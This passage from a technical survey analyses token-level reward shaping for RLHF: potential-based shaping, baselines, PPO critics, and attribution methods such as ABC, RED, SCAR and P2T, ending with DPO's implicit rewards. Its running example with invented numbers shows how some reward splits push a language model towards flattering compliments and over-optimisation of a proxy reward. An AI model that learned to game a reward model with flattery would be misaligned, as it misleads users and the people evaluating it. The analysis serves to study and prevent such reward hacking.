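The last term is the same for every policy, so the split ranks policies in the same order as the terminal reward. If the best policy under the terminal reward flatters, the best policy under the split flatters just as much. The split also leaves hackability, as Skalse and colleagues define it, unchanged, because shifting every policy's proxy total by the same amount does not affect which changes of policy raise the proxy and lower true quality.

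A KL penalty does not alter this. Li and colleagues use a standard formula for the policy that best trades the score off against the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the reference model writes the plain answer 100 times as often as the flattering one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The flattering answer scores 0.3 higher, so the best policy multiplies its odds by $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20, and writes the plain answer only about 5 times as often as the flattering one. The scores affect this result only through the difference between the two totals, which doesn't change when each total is split among tokens.

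A return-preserving split also creates no hacks that the terminal reward lacked. For example, a language model cannot gain reward by making a mistake and then correcting it, because the mistake lowers the total by as much as the correction raises it. Step rewards whose total is not fixed lack this protection.

The constant $c(x)$ must be outside the model's control, but in a conversation the second prompt contains the model's own first answer. Suppose the trainer subtracts a new prompt score at each turn, and that score is 0.1 after a helpful first answer and −0.4 after a confusing one. If the second turn ends with a score of 0.8, its reward is 0.7 after the helpful answer and 1.2 after the confusing one. The extra 0.5 might outweigh the reward the confusing answer lost on the first turn.

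### The same update with a different baseline

So far the argument concerns the best policy. With no discount, a similar result holds for each step of training. Let $q_t$ be the prefix score just before token $t$, so that $q_1$ is the score of the prompt and $q_{T+1}$ is the final score $R(x,y)$. The credit of token $t$ is $q_{t+1} - q_t$, and its return is

$$G_t = (q_{t+1} - q_t) + (q_{t+2} - q_{t+1}) + \dots + \big(R(x,y) - q_T\big) = R(x,y) - q_t.$$

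This is the terminal reward with a baseline of $q_t$. For the flattering answer, treating the added sentence as one step, the numbers are:

| | Yes | he | was | Compliment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix score before it | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Credit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Return with the split | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Return with a terminal reward | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The prefix score depends on the text so far and not on the next token, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, as with any other baseline. In the table, switching from the terminal reward to the split lowers the compliment's return from 1.1 to 0.3, but it also lowers the return for stopping after "was" from 0.8 to zero. The compliment therefore leads by 0.3 in both cases. Even a very inaccurate prefix score before the compliment would shift both returns equally.

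Splitting the score can change how noisy the updates are. Suppose the final score from some state has mean $V$ and variance $\sigma^2$. With a baseline $b$, the average squared size of the push is $\sigma^2 + (V-b)^2$, a rough measure of the noise. If answers that begin with "Yes" average 0.75, using a prefix score of 0.6 as the baseline adds only about 0.02 to $\sigma^2$, while having no baseline adds 0.56. But a reward model that has never learned to score unfinished text might give "Yes" a score of −1. That would add 3.06, so the split would make training noisier than having no baseline.

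Wiewiora found a related result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) for learners that keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. Giving such a learner a potential-based shaping reward leads to the same updates as adding the potential to its starting estimates.

For PPO, the head start goes to the critic. If the critic learns the values that fit the split reward, it should predict $V(s_t) - q_t$ instead of $V(s_t)$. Its surprise at each token is then

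$$(r_t + q_{t+1} - q_t) + \big(V(s_{t+1}) - q_{t+1}\big) - \big(V(s_t) - q_t\big) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with the potential $q$ set to zero once the answer is complete. This equals the surprise without the split. Li and colleagues prove that the advantage is unchanged and add that the split allows faster convergence. The proof can't explain the speed-up, though. Identical advantages would give identical updates, noise included, and training would be no faster. Any gain with PPO has to come from the period when the critic is still wrong, or from cases that it never learns to predict.

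Li and colleagues also tested how much the accuracy of the split matters. They added random noise to each token's reward and subtracted the noise's total from the final token's reward, so the response's return stayed the same. Training still reached higher rewards than with a terminal reward, even when the noise varied as much as the token rewards. This fits the baseline account, since noise unrelated to the text makes the updates less steady without pushing them in any particular direction.

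### When credit depends on later words

The derivation above leaves the rewards of earlier tokens out of a token's return. This is harmless with prefix-based credit, because those rewards are already fixed when the model chooses the token. With whole-text credit, however, later tokens can change them. For example, the credit of "Yes" may change when the model adds a compliment, and the usual return for the compliment ignores that change.

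Suppose a method divides the score of the finished answer in proportion to some measure of importance. If the model stops after "was", the three words and the end-of-text token each get a quarter of 0.8, so stopping earns 0.2. If the model adds the compliment, the total is 1.1, and the return for the choice depends on the share that the compliment gets, counting the end-of-text token after it as part of the same step:

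| Share of the compliment | Credit of the earlier words | Credit of the compliment | Lead over stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| 25% | 0.825 | 0.275 | 0.075 |
| 70% | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The compliment actually adds 0.3 to the score. All three splits preserve the total, but with a 10% share, training discourages the compliment, and with a 70% share, training encourages it almost twice as strongly as it should. The 10% split would equally discourage a useful correction that raised the score by 0.3 and got the same share, so it does not target flattery specifically.

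A trainer could avoid this bias by also counting the earlier rewards. Every token would then have the same return, the full 1.1, so the split would have no effect on the update. In a plain policy gradient, whole-text credit with a fixed total therefore either has no effect or risks pushing the model towards a different policy from the one that is best for the total. *RUDDER*'s return equivalence doesn't remove the problem, because it concerns the optimal policy for the total, not the bias from leaving out earlier rewards.

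Forbes and colleagues' general condition for safety is that, after the potentials cancel, the expected value of the remaining terms must not depend on the learner's next action. Their method for making arbitrary bonuses safe requires each bonus to be "future-agnostic", meaning later actions cannot change it. Credit that depends on later words fails this requirement, although its errors could happen to average out in a particular case.

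### The proof for attention-based credit

Chan and colleagues' method divides the score according to the attention that the reward model pays to each token of the finished response. They present a proof that the best policy stays the same, and conclude that there is "no danger of objective mismatch". The proof uses the theorem of Ng and colleagues with the potential

$$\Phi(s_t) = R(x,y) \sum_{k<t} \alpha_k,$$

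where $\alpha_k$ is the attention weight of token $k$ and the weights of a response add up to 1. The potential is the part of the final score that has been paid out so far.

The theorem needs a potential that depends only on the state, but $R(x,y)$ and the weights both depend on the finished text. In the table above, the prefix "Yes, he was" has a potential of 0.6 if the model stops there, but 0.99 if it adds a compliment with a 10% share. Chan and colleagues note that the prefix determines the finished text if the model always picks its most probable next token, and that one could otherwise average over the possible continuations. But training samples many continuations, and the reward for each is calculated from that response's own weights, not an average.

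The potential also doesn't return to zero at the end of the response. It equals the whole score there, so the shaping rewards add up to $R(x,y)$ instead of cancelling. The basic version of the method adds them to the terminal reward, which doubles the total. Doubling every total doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the conclusion about the best policy is correct when there is no KL penalty, though for a simpler reason than the one in the proof.

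With a KL penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the earlier example, the best policy multiplied the odds of flattery by about 20. With a doubled score, the factor is $e^{0.6/0.1}$, or about 400. The best policy therefore goes from writing the plain answer 5 times as often as the flattering one to writing the flattering one 4 times as often.

Chan and colleagues avoid this doubling in a second version, which keeps the total fixed by taking a weighted average of the split reward and the terminal reward. Their experiments also keep the total fixed, so doubling cannot account for the results. They note that the proof would not apply if the split reward had all the weight. The argument from totals still applies, because the rewards add up to $R(x,y)$ at any weighting. The bias from later words is a separate problem that can arise whenever the split reward has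 any weight.

### Where the guarantee stops

Discounting breaks the simplest version of the split, in which each token's reward is the difference between successive prefix scores. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a compliment that raises the score by 0.3 adds 0.3 to the total reward at the start of an answer but only 0.11 after 100 tokens. The model can gain by moving its flattery to the opening sentence, even if the final score stays the same. Using $\gamma q_{t+1} - q_t$ restores the guarantee, but it adds a small penalty or bonus at every token. At a constant prefix score of 0.8, the penalty is 0.008 per token. RLHF almost always sets $\gamma$ to 1, so this matters more for methods borrowed from robotics than for language models.

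Critics cause trouble more often. Suppose an untrained critic predicts zero everywhere and $\lambda$ is 0.95. In a 300-token answer, almost none of a terminal reward reaches a compliment in the first sentence, while the split gives the compliment its 0.3 immediately. The two rewards then give quite different updates on average. With the split, the model may learn to open with flattery much sooner, though it would also learn sooner to open with the right answer.

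A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model, as in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, has the opposite problem. It already predicts the prefix scores, so the split subtracts them a second time. After "Yes", the effective baseline is 1.2 instead of 0.6, although the expected final score is only 0.75. The critic has to unlearn the prefix scores before the split can help.

In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, success during training depended on the choice of potential, even though all the potentials have the same guarantee. When the potential was the negative of the length of the shortest safe path to the goal, the success rate in the lava task averaged 84% over training, compared with 56% with no shaping and 45% when the potential used straight-line distance. The advantage of the path-based potential over no shaping was borderline ($p = 0.0499$) but clearer when the learner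 had a narrower view ($p = 0.007$).

The straight-line potential also led the learner into the lava. Falling in ends the attempt, which resets the potential from a negative number to zero and so gives a bonus. Halfway to the goal, that bonus is about 0.5, while the best step forward gives about 0.12. The shaping rewards for a whole attempt add up to the same total whether it ends in lava or at the goal, so falling in is never the best policy. Yet during the first sixth of training, 53% of attempts ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. A learner can therefore favor a bonus for a while even when it doesn't increase the total reward for the attempt.

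Some failures are still unexplained. With the narrow view and no lava, 3 of 10 runs with the path-based potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while every run without shaping learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small per-step bonus created by discounting was the cause. They shifted the potential to turn the bonus into a penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed. One possible explanation they give is that the critic could not learn the shifted values from the little it saw.

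PPO's clipping limits the guarantee in another way. Suppose the critic predicts zero, an answer scores 0.8, and the prefix score before one of its tokens was 0.9. The terminal reward pushes that token's probability up, while the split pushes it down slightly. In a plain policy gradient, such differences cancel when averaged over the tokens the model could have chosen. But PPO usually takes several steps on each batch of responses, and after the first step it starts to discard updates based on their sign and how far each token's probability has already moved, so the differences may no longer cancel.

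Averaging the update over the tokens of each response, as Li and colleagues' version of PPO does, has a similar effect. Suppose there is no critic, and the compliment lengthens the answer from 4 tokens to 24, counting the end-of-text token. With a terminal reward, the push towards stopping is 0.8 divided by 4, or 0.2, and the push towards the compliment is 1.1 divided by 24, or about 0.05, so training favours stopping. With the split, the push towards stopping is zero and the push towards the compliment is 0.3 divided by 24, or about 0.01, so training favours the compliment. A baseline cancels only if it has the same weight for every choice, and here its weight depends on the length of the response. Using the same divisor for all responses would avoid the problem.

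Real training also stops long before it reaches the best policy under the proxy, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not cover the policies along the way. A split that speeds up learning will give the model a higher proxy reward after the same number of steps, and may take it further into over-optimisation. Chan and colleagues accept that a method designed to improve optimisation could worsen over-fitting to the reward model. A fair test would therefore compare models trained with and without the split at the same proxy reward, or at the same distance from the reference model, as well as after the same number of steps. The models might still differ, because a split can change the order in which a model learns things. Stopping early would leave less flattery at a given proxy reward if the split speeds up the learning of correct openings more than the learning of compliments, and more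 flattery if it does the reverse.

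## Reading token credit out of a trained reward model

Some methods use the intermediate numbers a reward model computes to divide its single score among the response's tokens. Others run the model again on altered versions of the response. In their basic form, neither kind changes the reward model.

This section uses the flattering Disney answer as its example throughout. The answer has three pieces, "Yes,", "he was." and "What a brilliant question!", and it scores 1.1. The numbers are again invented. Each piece counts as one token, and the last piece includes the end-of-text token.

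### Attention as a share of the score

Reward models are usually transformers, networks that process text in layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from other positions as a weighted average,

$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k.$$

Here $v_k$ is a list of numbers that the network computes at position $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the attention weight of that position. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each layer has several heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

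Attention Based Credit (ABC), the method of Chan and colleagues, takes the last layer's weights at the final position, from which the reward model computes its score. It averages them over the heads, drops the prompt, rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, and multiplies each by the score:

| | Prompt | Yes, | he was. | What a brilliant question! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
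| Head 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Share of the response | | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Credit | | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

A mixing weight $w$ between 0 and 1 then combines these credits with the terminal reward $r_t$:

$$\tilde r_t = w\,\alpha_t R(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_t.$$

With $w = 0.5$, each credit is halved and the remaining 0.55 is added at the end, so the compliment gets 0.88. The total is still 1.1.

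ABC adds almost no computation because the reward model already produces the attention weights when it scores a response. But ABC needs access to the reward model's internals, and the reward model must split text into tokens the same way as the language model. If the language model generates "brilliant" as two tokens and the reward model processes it as one, there is a single attention weight for two choices and no obvious way to divide it. Chan and colleagues note that this makes it harder to use reward models that other people have published. They also tried taking the weights from the language model being trained. That should avoid the mismatch, but those weights reflect how the language model generated the text, which may have little to do with how the reward model scored it.

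Because attention weights are positive, every token's credit has the same sign as the answer's total score, even when the answer has both good and bad sentences. Chan and colleagues argue that such an answer will tend to score near zero, so the error has little effect on training. They also suggest DeepLIFT, an attribution method that can give negative credit but needs much more computation.

A more basic objection is that a token's attention weight need not reflect its causal influence on the score. The effect of position $k$ depends on $v_k$ as well as $\alpha_k$, so a token with a large weight may hardly move the score. By the last layer, the numbers at one position also contain information from earlier positions, so the full stop at the end of a sentence may represent the whole sentence. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example from a film review that ends in "a deeply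 powerful and moving story." ABC gives a large share of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) raise the same doubt and cite Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention Is Not Explanation*.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, reports a direct test on ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which the task is to find the first mistake. Methods are scored by F1, which is high only if a method does well on both flawed and correct solutions. ABC reached 24.7, against 44.9 for a model of the same size whose training made its prefix scores meaningful. A much larger process reward model with step labels reached 78.3. The task is hard for ABC because it can't mark a step as harmful in an answer with a positive score. However,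 ABC was meant only as a guide that takes little compute, and a trainer can limit its influence with the mixing weight.

### Differences between prefix scores

RED credits each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. To get these scores, Li and colleagues apply the model's scoring layer to the internal state at every token, not just the last. In a model that reads from left to right, each state depends only on the text so far, so a single pass gives the scores for all prefixes. In the example, the scores are 0.1 for the prompt and then 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1, so the credits are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

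RED has a mixing weight too. With $q_t$ for the prefix score just before token $t$,

$$\tilde r_t = w\,(q_{t+1} - q_t) + (1-w)\,r_t, \qquad \sum_t \tilde r_t = R(x,y) - w\,q_1.$$

At $w = 0.5$, the three pieces get 0.25, 0.10 and 0.70, which add up to 1.05, the score of 1.1 minus half of the prompt's 0.1. Li and colleagues found that $w = 1$ usually works well. They consider the prompt term itself useful because it encourages exploration on some prompts and caution on others. Any such effect probably fades once the critic learns the constant.

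This again adds almost no computation, and the two models must again use the same tokens. The reward model must also process text from left to right, because a bidirectional model, such as one built on DeBERTa, would need a separate pass for every prefix.

RED gives prefix-based credit because its formula uses nothing after token $t$, although Li and colleagues describe their rewards as dependent on the complete sequence. ABC gives whole-text credit.

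### How far to trust a prefix score

Rashid and colleagues proved that training a reward model on finished responses leaves its scores for unfinished ones undetermined. Nikulkov measured the problem in practice on seven reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On held-out pairs, ordinary reward models picked the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time when given the complete texts, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given the first half of each, where guessing gives 50%.

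The scores also change sharply from one token to the next. In the model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the average squared change was 9.2, so a typical change was about 3 points. RED would assign these changes to the tokens as credit. Between two finished answers, a 3-point lead means that 95% of labellers should prefer the higher-scoring one, and a typical token is unlikely to matter that much.

Other measurements look better. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used the reward model ArmoRM to score the first 100 tokens of answers and then the complete answers, and found a correlation of 0.81 between the two scores. Some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, though, so their two scores were for the same text. The correlation also seems to pool answers to different prompts, and the two scores would correlate if some prompts get high scores whatever the answer. Nikulkov's test compares two answers to the same prompt,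 which is closer to what training needs. The scoring method may also matter, because scoring a cut-off text as if it were a finished answer is closer to the reward model's training than taking a score in mid-sentence.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found, on 50 prompts, that the correlation between partial and final scores rises steadily as the text grows. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) likewise argues that longer prefixes are easier to judge. Some of the rise is inevitable, because a long prefix is most of the finished text. Better scores on long prefixes also do little to support RED, which is supposed to help most with early words like "Yes".

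This unreliability does limited harm to RED's training, because in a plain policy gradient inaccurate prefix scores only add noise. But it can mislead an engineer who reads the credits as an explanation.

The remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes too. Rashid and colleagues do this by assuming that every prefix of the preferred response beats the prefix of the same length from the rejected one. They minimise the average of

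$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w^{1:i}) - r(x, y_l^{1:i})\big)$$

for each length $i$, where $y^{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens. The assumption is often wrong for a particular pair, since a rejected answer may start well and go wrong only in its last sentence. With enough data, however, the difference between two prefix scores comes to reflect the chance that the first prefix belongs to the preferred response.

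Nikulkov keeps the ordinary loss and adds two penalties:

$$a \sum_t \big(q_t - R(x,y)\big)^2 + b \sum_t \big(q_t - q_{t+1}\big)^2.$$

The first moves each prefix score towards the final score, and the second moves it towards the next prefix score. Both adjust only $q_t$ and treat the target as fixed. The mean of a set of values is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. So if half of the training answers that begin with "Yes" score 0.9 and the other half score 0.6, the prefix score of "Yes" moves towards 0.75. RED's credit for a token would then be an estimate of its advantage.

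With these penalties, the Llama model's accuracy on half-finished texts rose from 51% to 85%, and the largest model's from 60% to 89%. Accuracy on complete texts hardly changed. The first halves evidently contained enough information to choose between the responses, but the ordinary models had not learned to use it. One of the smaller models improved only from 52% to 58%.

In the Llama model, the average squared difference between prefix scores and the final score fell from 13.6 to 1.2. RED's return at a token is the final score minus the prefix score, so without a critic, the average squared weight it gives a token's update on these responses would be about one-eleventh as large.

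Nikulkov also gave the reward models a prompt asking for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and an answer with 10 in place of 8. The ordinary model's prefix scores were noisy throughout. The retrained model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the later, correct numbers.

Even after this training, a prefix score is only an approximate forecast, based on continuations like those in the training data. The language model may continue differently, and more so as its own training goes on. The score also reflects what usually follows the prefix rather than the quality of the prefix itself. If answers with a warm opening usually go on to flatter, and the reward model scores flattery highly, the opening earns credit before any flattery appears.

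### Shapley values for three spans

SCAR, the method of Cao and colleagues, treats the pieces of a response as players in a cooperative game. The value $v(S)$ of a set of pieces $S$ is the reward model's score for a text that contains only those pieces, in their original order, with empty spaces in place of the others. The empty set has a value of zero. For the Disney answer, suppose the scores are:

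| Pieces present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Yes, | 0.6 |
| he was. | 0.5 |
| Compliment | 0.2 |
| Yes, he was. | 0.8 |
| Yes, + compliment | 0.9 |
| he was. + compliment | 0.7 |
| All three | 1.1 |

The pieces can join the text in six orders. Each row of the next table gives the amount by which each piece raises the score when it joins:

| Order of arrival | Yes, | he was. | Compliment |
|---|---|---|---|
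| Yes, / he was. / compliment | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Yes, / compliment / he was. | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| he was. / Yes, / compliment | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| he was. / compliment / Yes, | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| compliment / Yes, / he was. | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| compliment / he was. / Yes, | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

For $N$ pieces, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

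where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in $S$ arrive before piece $i$. SCAR pays each value at the last token of its piece and can mix the result with the terminal reward, as ABC and RED do.

The Shapley value gives "he was." 0.35, compared with 0.2 from RED. Either "Yes," or "he was." would answer the question on its own. The Shapley value splits the credit for what they have in common, while RED gives it all to whichever comes first.

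Shapley values can be negative. In Cao and colleagues' example, a film review calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through". Several of those words get negative credit, while "moving" gets +4.0 and "powerful" gets +2.2.

Each part's credit depends on the whole text, including the words after it. If the answer had stopped after "he was.", the same calculation would give "Yes," 0.45 and "he was." 0.35. Adding the compliment raises the score by 0.30, but 0.05 of that goes to "Yes,", raising its credit to 0.50, and the compliment gets only 0.25. The usual return for the compliment leaves out the 0.05 because it went to an earlier word, so training slightly undervalues the compliment.

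The exact calculation needs a score for every combination of pieces, which means scoring 8 texts for three pieces and over a million for twenty. Cao and colleagues limit the number of pieces by splitting very short responses into single tokens, medium ones into phrases from a grammatical analysis, and long ones into sentences.

They then replace the Shapley values with Owen values, which come from the same game but put the pieces into groups. The calculation uses only orders in which the members of a group arrive together, so when a piece arrives, every other group is either wholly present or wholly absent. This reduces the number of texts to roughly $N^2$ for $N$ pieces, or 400 for twenty.

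Koo and colleagues also use Owen values, which they write are provably equal to the Shapley values, but the two differ in their own worked example. The example gives a score for every masked version of "I like apples". From those scores, the Shapley values of the three words are 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, while the Owen values are 0.30, 0.60 and 1.20 when "I" and "like" are grouped. The choice of groups therefore affects the credit, though only slightly here.

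### Scoring texts with holes

Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, proposes Shapley credit as the solution to unreliable prefix scores. Zhang, who also co-wrote the SCAR paper, argues that the reward model was not trained on unfinished texts, whereas SCAR assigns credit within a finished response.

Most of the texts that SCAR has to score are incomplete versions of the finished response, such as "he was." on its own or "Yes," followed by a gap and a compliment. When the pieces are single tokens, most combinations are scattered words, which are further from ordinary writing than a prefix, because a prefix is normal text up to the point where it stops. Christian and colleagues found that reward models disagreed markedly with one another on one-word answers, so there is little reason to expect sensible scores for fragments. Cao and colleagues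 list as a limitation that SCAR assumes partial texts receive meaningful scores.

Cao and colleagues also describe a better definition of $v(S)$, in which the trainer would keep the pieces in $S$, have the language model fill in the rest many times, and average the scores. The reward model would then score only natural text. But this requires generating new text for every combination, so they use empty spaces for the missing pieces instead.

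An advantage of SCAR is that errors in the intermediate scores, however large, leave the total correct and only move credit from one piece to another. These errors can still bias the updates, as with any whole-text credit.

### Replacing one token at a time

Instead of trying every combination, *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* replaces one token at a time with a null token and sees how far the score falls:

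$$I_i = R(y) - R(y \text{ with token } i \text{ replaced}).$$

The null token is the padding token, a meaningless token that programs add to short texts to bring them to a common length. The method, P2T, is for process reward models, which score steps of reasoning, but the calculation is the same for a preference score. If the padding token acts like a blank, the influences in the Disney answer are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. They add up to only 0.9 because "Yes," and "he was." can partly replace each other.

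This takes one extra pass for each token, so P2T estimates the influences from a gradient instead. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding $e_i$. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} R$ shows how the score responds to a tiny change in that embedding, and the method extends this response in a straight line all the way to the null token's embedding $e_\varnothing$:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

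One forward pass and one backward pass through the reward model give the estimates for all tokens. This requires access to the reward model's internals, and the model must split text into the same tokens as the language model.

The straight-line estimate can be badly wrong where the score levels off. Suppose a step's score is $\sigma(z)$, and a crucial token raises $z$ from 0 to 4. The score rises from 0.5 to 0.98, so the token's true influence is 0.48. But the slope at $z = 4$ is only 0.018, so the estimate is $4 \times 0.018$, or 0.07. Replacing that slope with the average of the slopes at $z = 1$ and $z = 3$ would give 0.48. The paper also has a version based on integrated gradients, which averages gradients in this way between the null token and the real one.

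P2T then converts the influences into rewards:

$$\tilde r_i = R + \omega R\,\frac{e^{I_i}}{\sum_j e^{I_j}}, \qquad \omega = 0.6.$$

The fraction, called a softmax, turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Influences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 become shares of 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, which is almost an even split. If the reward model's scores were ten times as large, the shares would be 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The scale of the scores therefore affects how sharply the method separates tokens.

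Under this formula, the token rewards don't add up to the original reward, although the paper states that they do. Each token gets the full $R$ before any share is added, so the three pieces get 1.34, 1.30 and 1.32, or 3.96 in total. P2T adds each token's reward only to that token's own advantage and does not sum rewards over the rest of the response, so the extra amounts don't build up in a return. Still, the guarantees for return-preserving splits don't cover P2T.

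The choice of null token also affects accuracy. Accuracy after training on maths problems was 53.8% with the padding token and 50.3% with the end-of-text token. An average of all embeddings and an embedding of zeros gave accuracies between these two.

### Searching for the best mixture

Koo and colleagues start from the view that any single explanation of a score is noisy, and combine several. One is SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. Another is LIME, which masks random sets of tokens, scores the results and fits a linear formula to them:

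$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked, and the fitted $\phi_i$ is the token's credit. The method converts each set of credits into shares with a softmax, multiplies the shares by the score, and takes a weighted average of the results and the terminal reward. It can include attention weights in the same way. With the Shapley values from the SCAR example and weights of 0.8 on SHAP and 0.2 on the terminal reward, the three pieces of the Disney answer get 0.33, 0.29 and 0.48.

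Bayesian optimisation chooses the weights. Each trial trains the language model briefly on 80 samples using one set of weights, then records the average reward on held-out prompts. The first five of the 25 trials use weights spread out over the possible values. After that, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts how well untried weights would do and how uncertain each prediction is, and the search uses these predictions to pick a promising set. A full training run then uses the best weights.

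Most of the compute goes into the explanations. According to Koo and colleagues, SHAP needs at most n² reward-model passes for a response of n tokens, or 40,000 passes for 200 tokens.

Each trial continues from the best model so far, so weights tried late in the search have an advantage over those tried early. The search also selects the mixture that raises the proxy reward (the reward model's own score) fastest, so if compliments raise it fastest, a mixture that favours compliments will do well.

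When the total score is negative, the softmax penalizes better sentences more. In the travel answer, the correct opening hours are worth 1 and the invented ticket price is worth −1.5, for a total of −0.5. The softmax assigns 92% of that total to the opening hours, so the correct sentence receives −0.46 and the invented one −0.04.

### The same answer on a shifted scale

Preferences determine the scores for a prompt only up to a constant, yet subtracting 2 from all of them changes the credit that most of these methods give. The table shows the Disney answer before and after such a shift, with no terminal reward mixed in and the pieces in their original order:

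| Method | Credit depends on | Original scores | All scores lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Whole text | 0.33, 0.11, 0.66 | −0.27, −0.09, −0.54 |
| RED | Prefix | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 |
| SCAR | Whole text | 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 | −0.17, −0.32, −0.42 |
| P2T | Whole text | 1.34, 1.30, 1.32 | −1.10, −1.06, −1.08 |
| SHAP with softmax | Whole text | 0.42, 0.36, 0.32 | −0.34, −0.29, −0.27 |

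The shift doesn't affect RED because it cancels in each difference. SCAR fixes the value of the empty text at zero, so the shift is split equally among the three pieces. ABC multiplies the total by positive shares, so when the shift makes the total negative, the compliment goes from getting the largest reward to getting the largest penalty. P2T may avoid the problem in its intended use, because process reward models often output probabilities, which have a fixed zero.

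Shifting every score by the same amount can reverse what the model learns with ABC, whereas a baseline removes the shift when the reward is terminal. Suppose the end-of-text token would get a quarter of the attention if the model stopped after "he was." On the original scale, stopping receives 0.20 and the compliment receives 0.66, so the compliment leads by 0.46. On the lower scale, stopping receives −0.30 and the compliment receives −0.54, so the compliment trails by 0.24. The true difference is 0.30 in the compliment's favour on both scales. Trainers can shift the scores to average zero, which makes different reward models comparable, but the choice of zero is still arbitrary, and with ABC it affects whether training encourages the compliment.

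## Training a model to give token rewards from whole-response preferences

A model can also learn from whole-response preferences to give each token its own reward, so there is no separate score to divide among the tokens. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, which trains the language model directly on the preferences, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Comparing the model's token probabilities before and after this training gives a reward for each token.

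### The reward inside a DPO-trained model

DPO starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, here with a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

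The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses. DPO therefore puts the model it is training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ and minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with a scaled log-ratio as the score. The log-ratio is called the implicit reward. Like the KL penalty, it breaks up into one term per token:

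$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Each term has the same form as the KL penalty for that token, with the opposite sign. Unlike the penalty, it reflects what people liked, because their preferences caused the change in probability.

Suppose "Yes, he was." scores 0.8, the same answer with a compliment scores 1.1, and "No, he wasn't." scores −0.2. The reference model opens with "Yes" or "No" equally often and adds the compliment to 10% of its "Yes" answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy and its implicit rewards are:

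| Choice | Reference probability | Trained probability | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open with "Yes," | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 0.29 |
| Open with "No," | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.75 |
| Stop after "Yes, he was." | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Add the compliment | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.68 | 0.26 |

The words "he was." get a reward of 0, because both models always write them after "Yes,". The plain answer totals 0.25, the flattering one 0.55 and the wrong one −0.75. Each total is 0.55 below that answer's original score, so the differences between answers are unchanged, including the 0.30 that the compliment adds.

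### What the token-level reading proves

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues derive it again with each token as a separate action. They assume that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with the sum of some token rewards $r_t$ as the score. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected total from state $s$ onward after subtracting the KL penalties. Then

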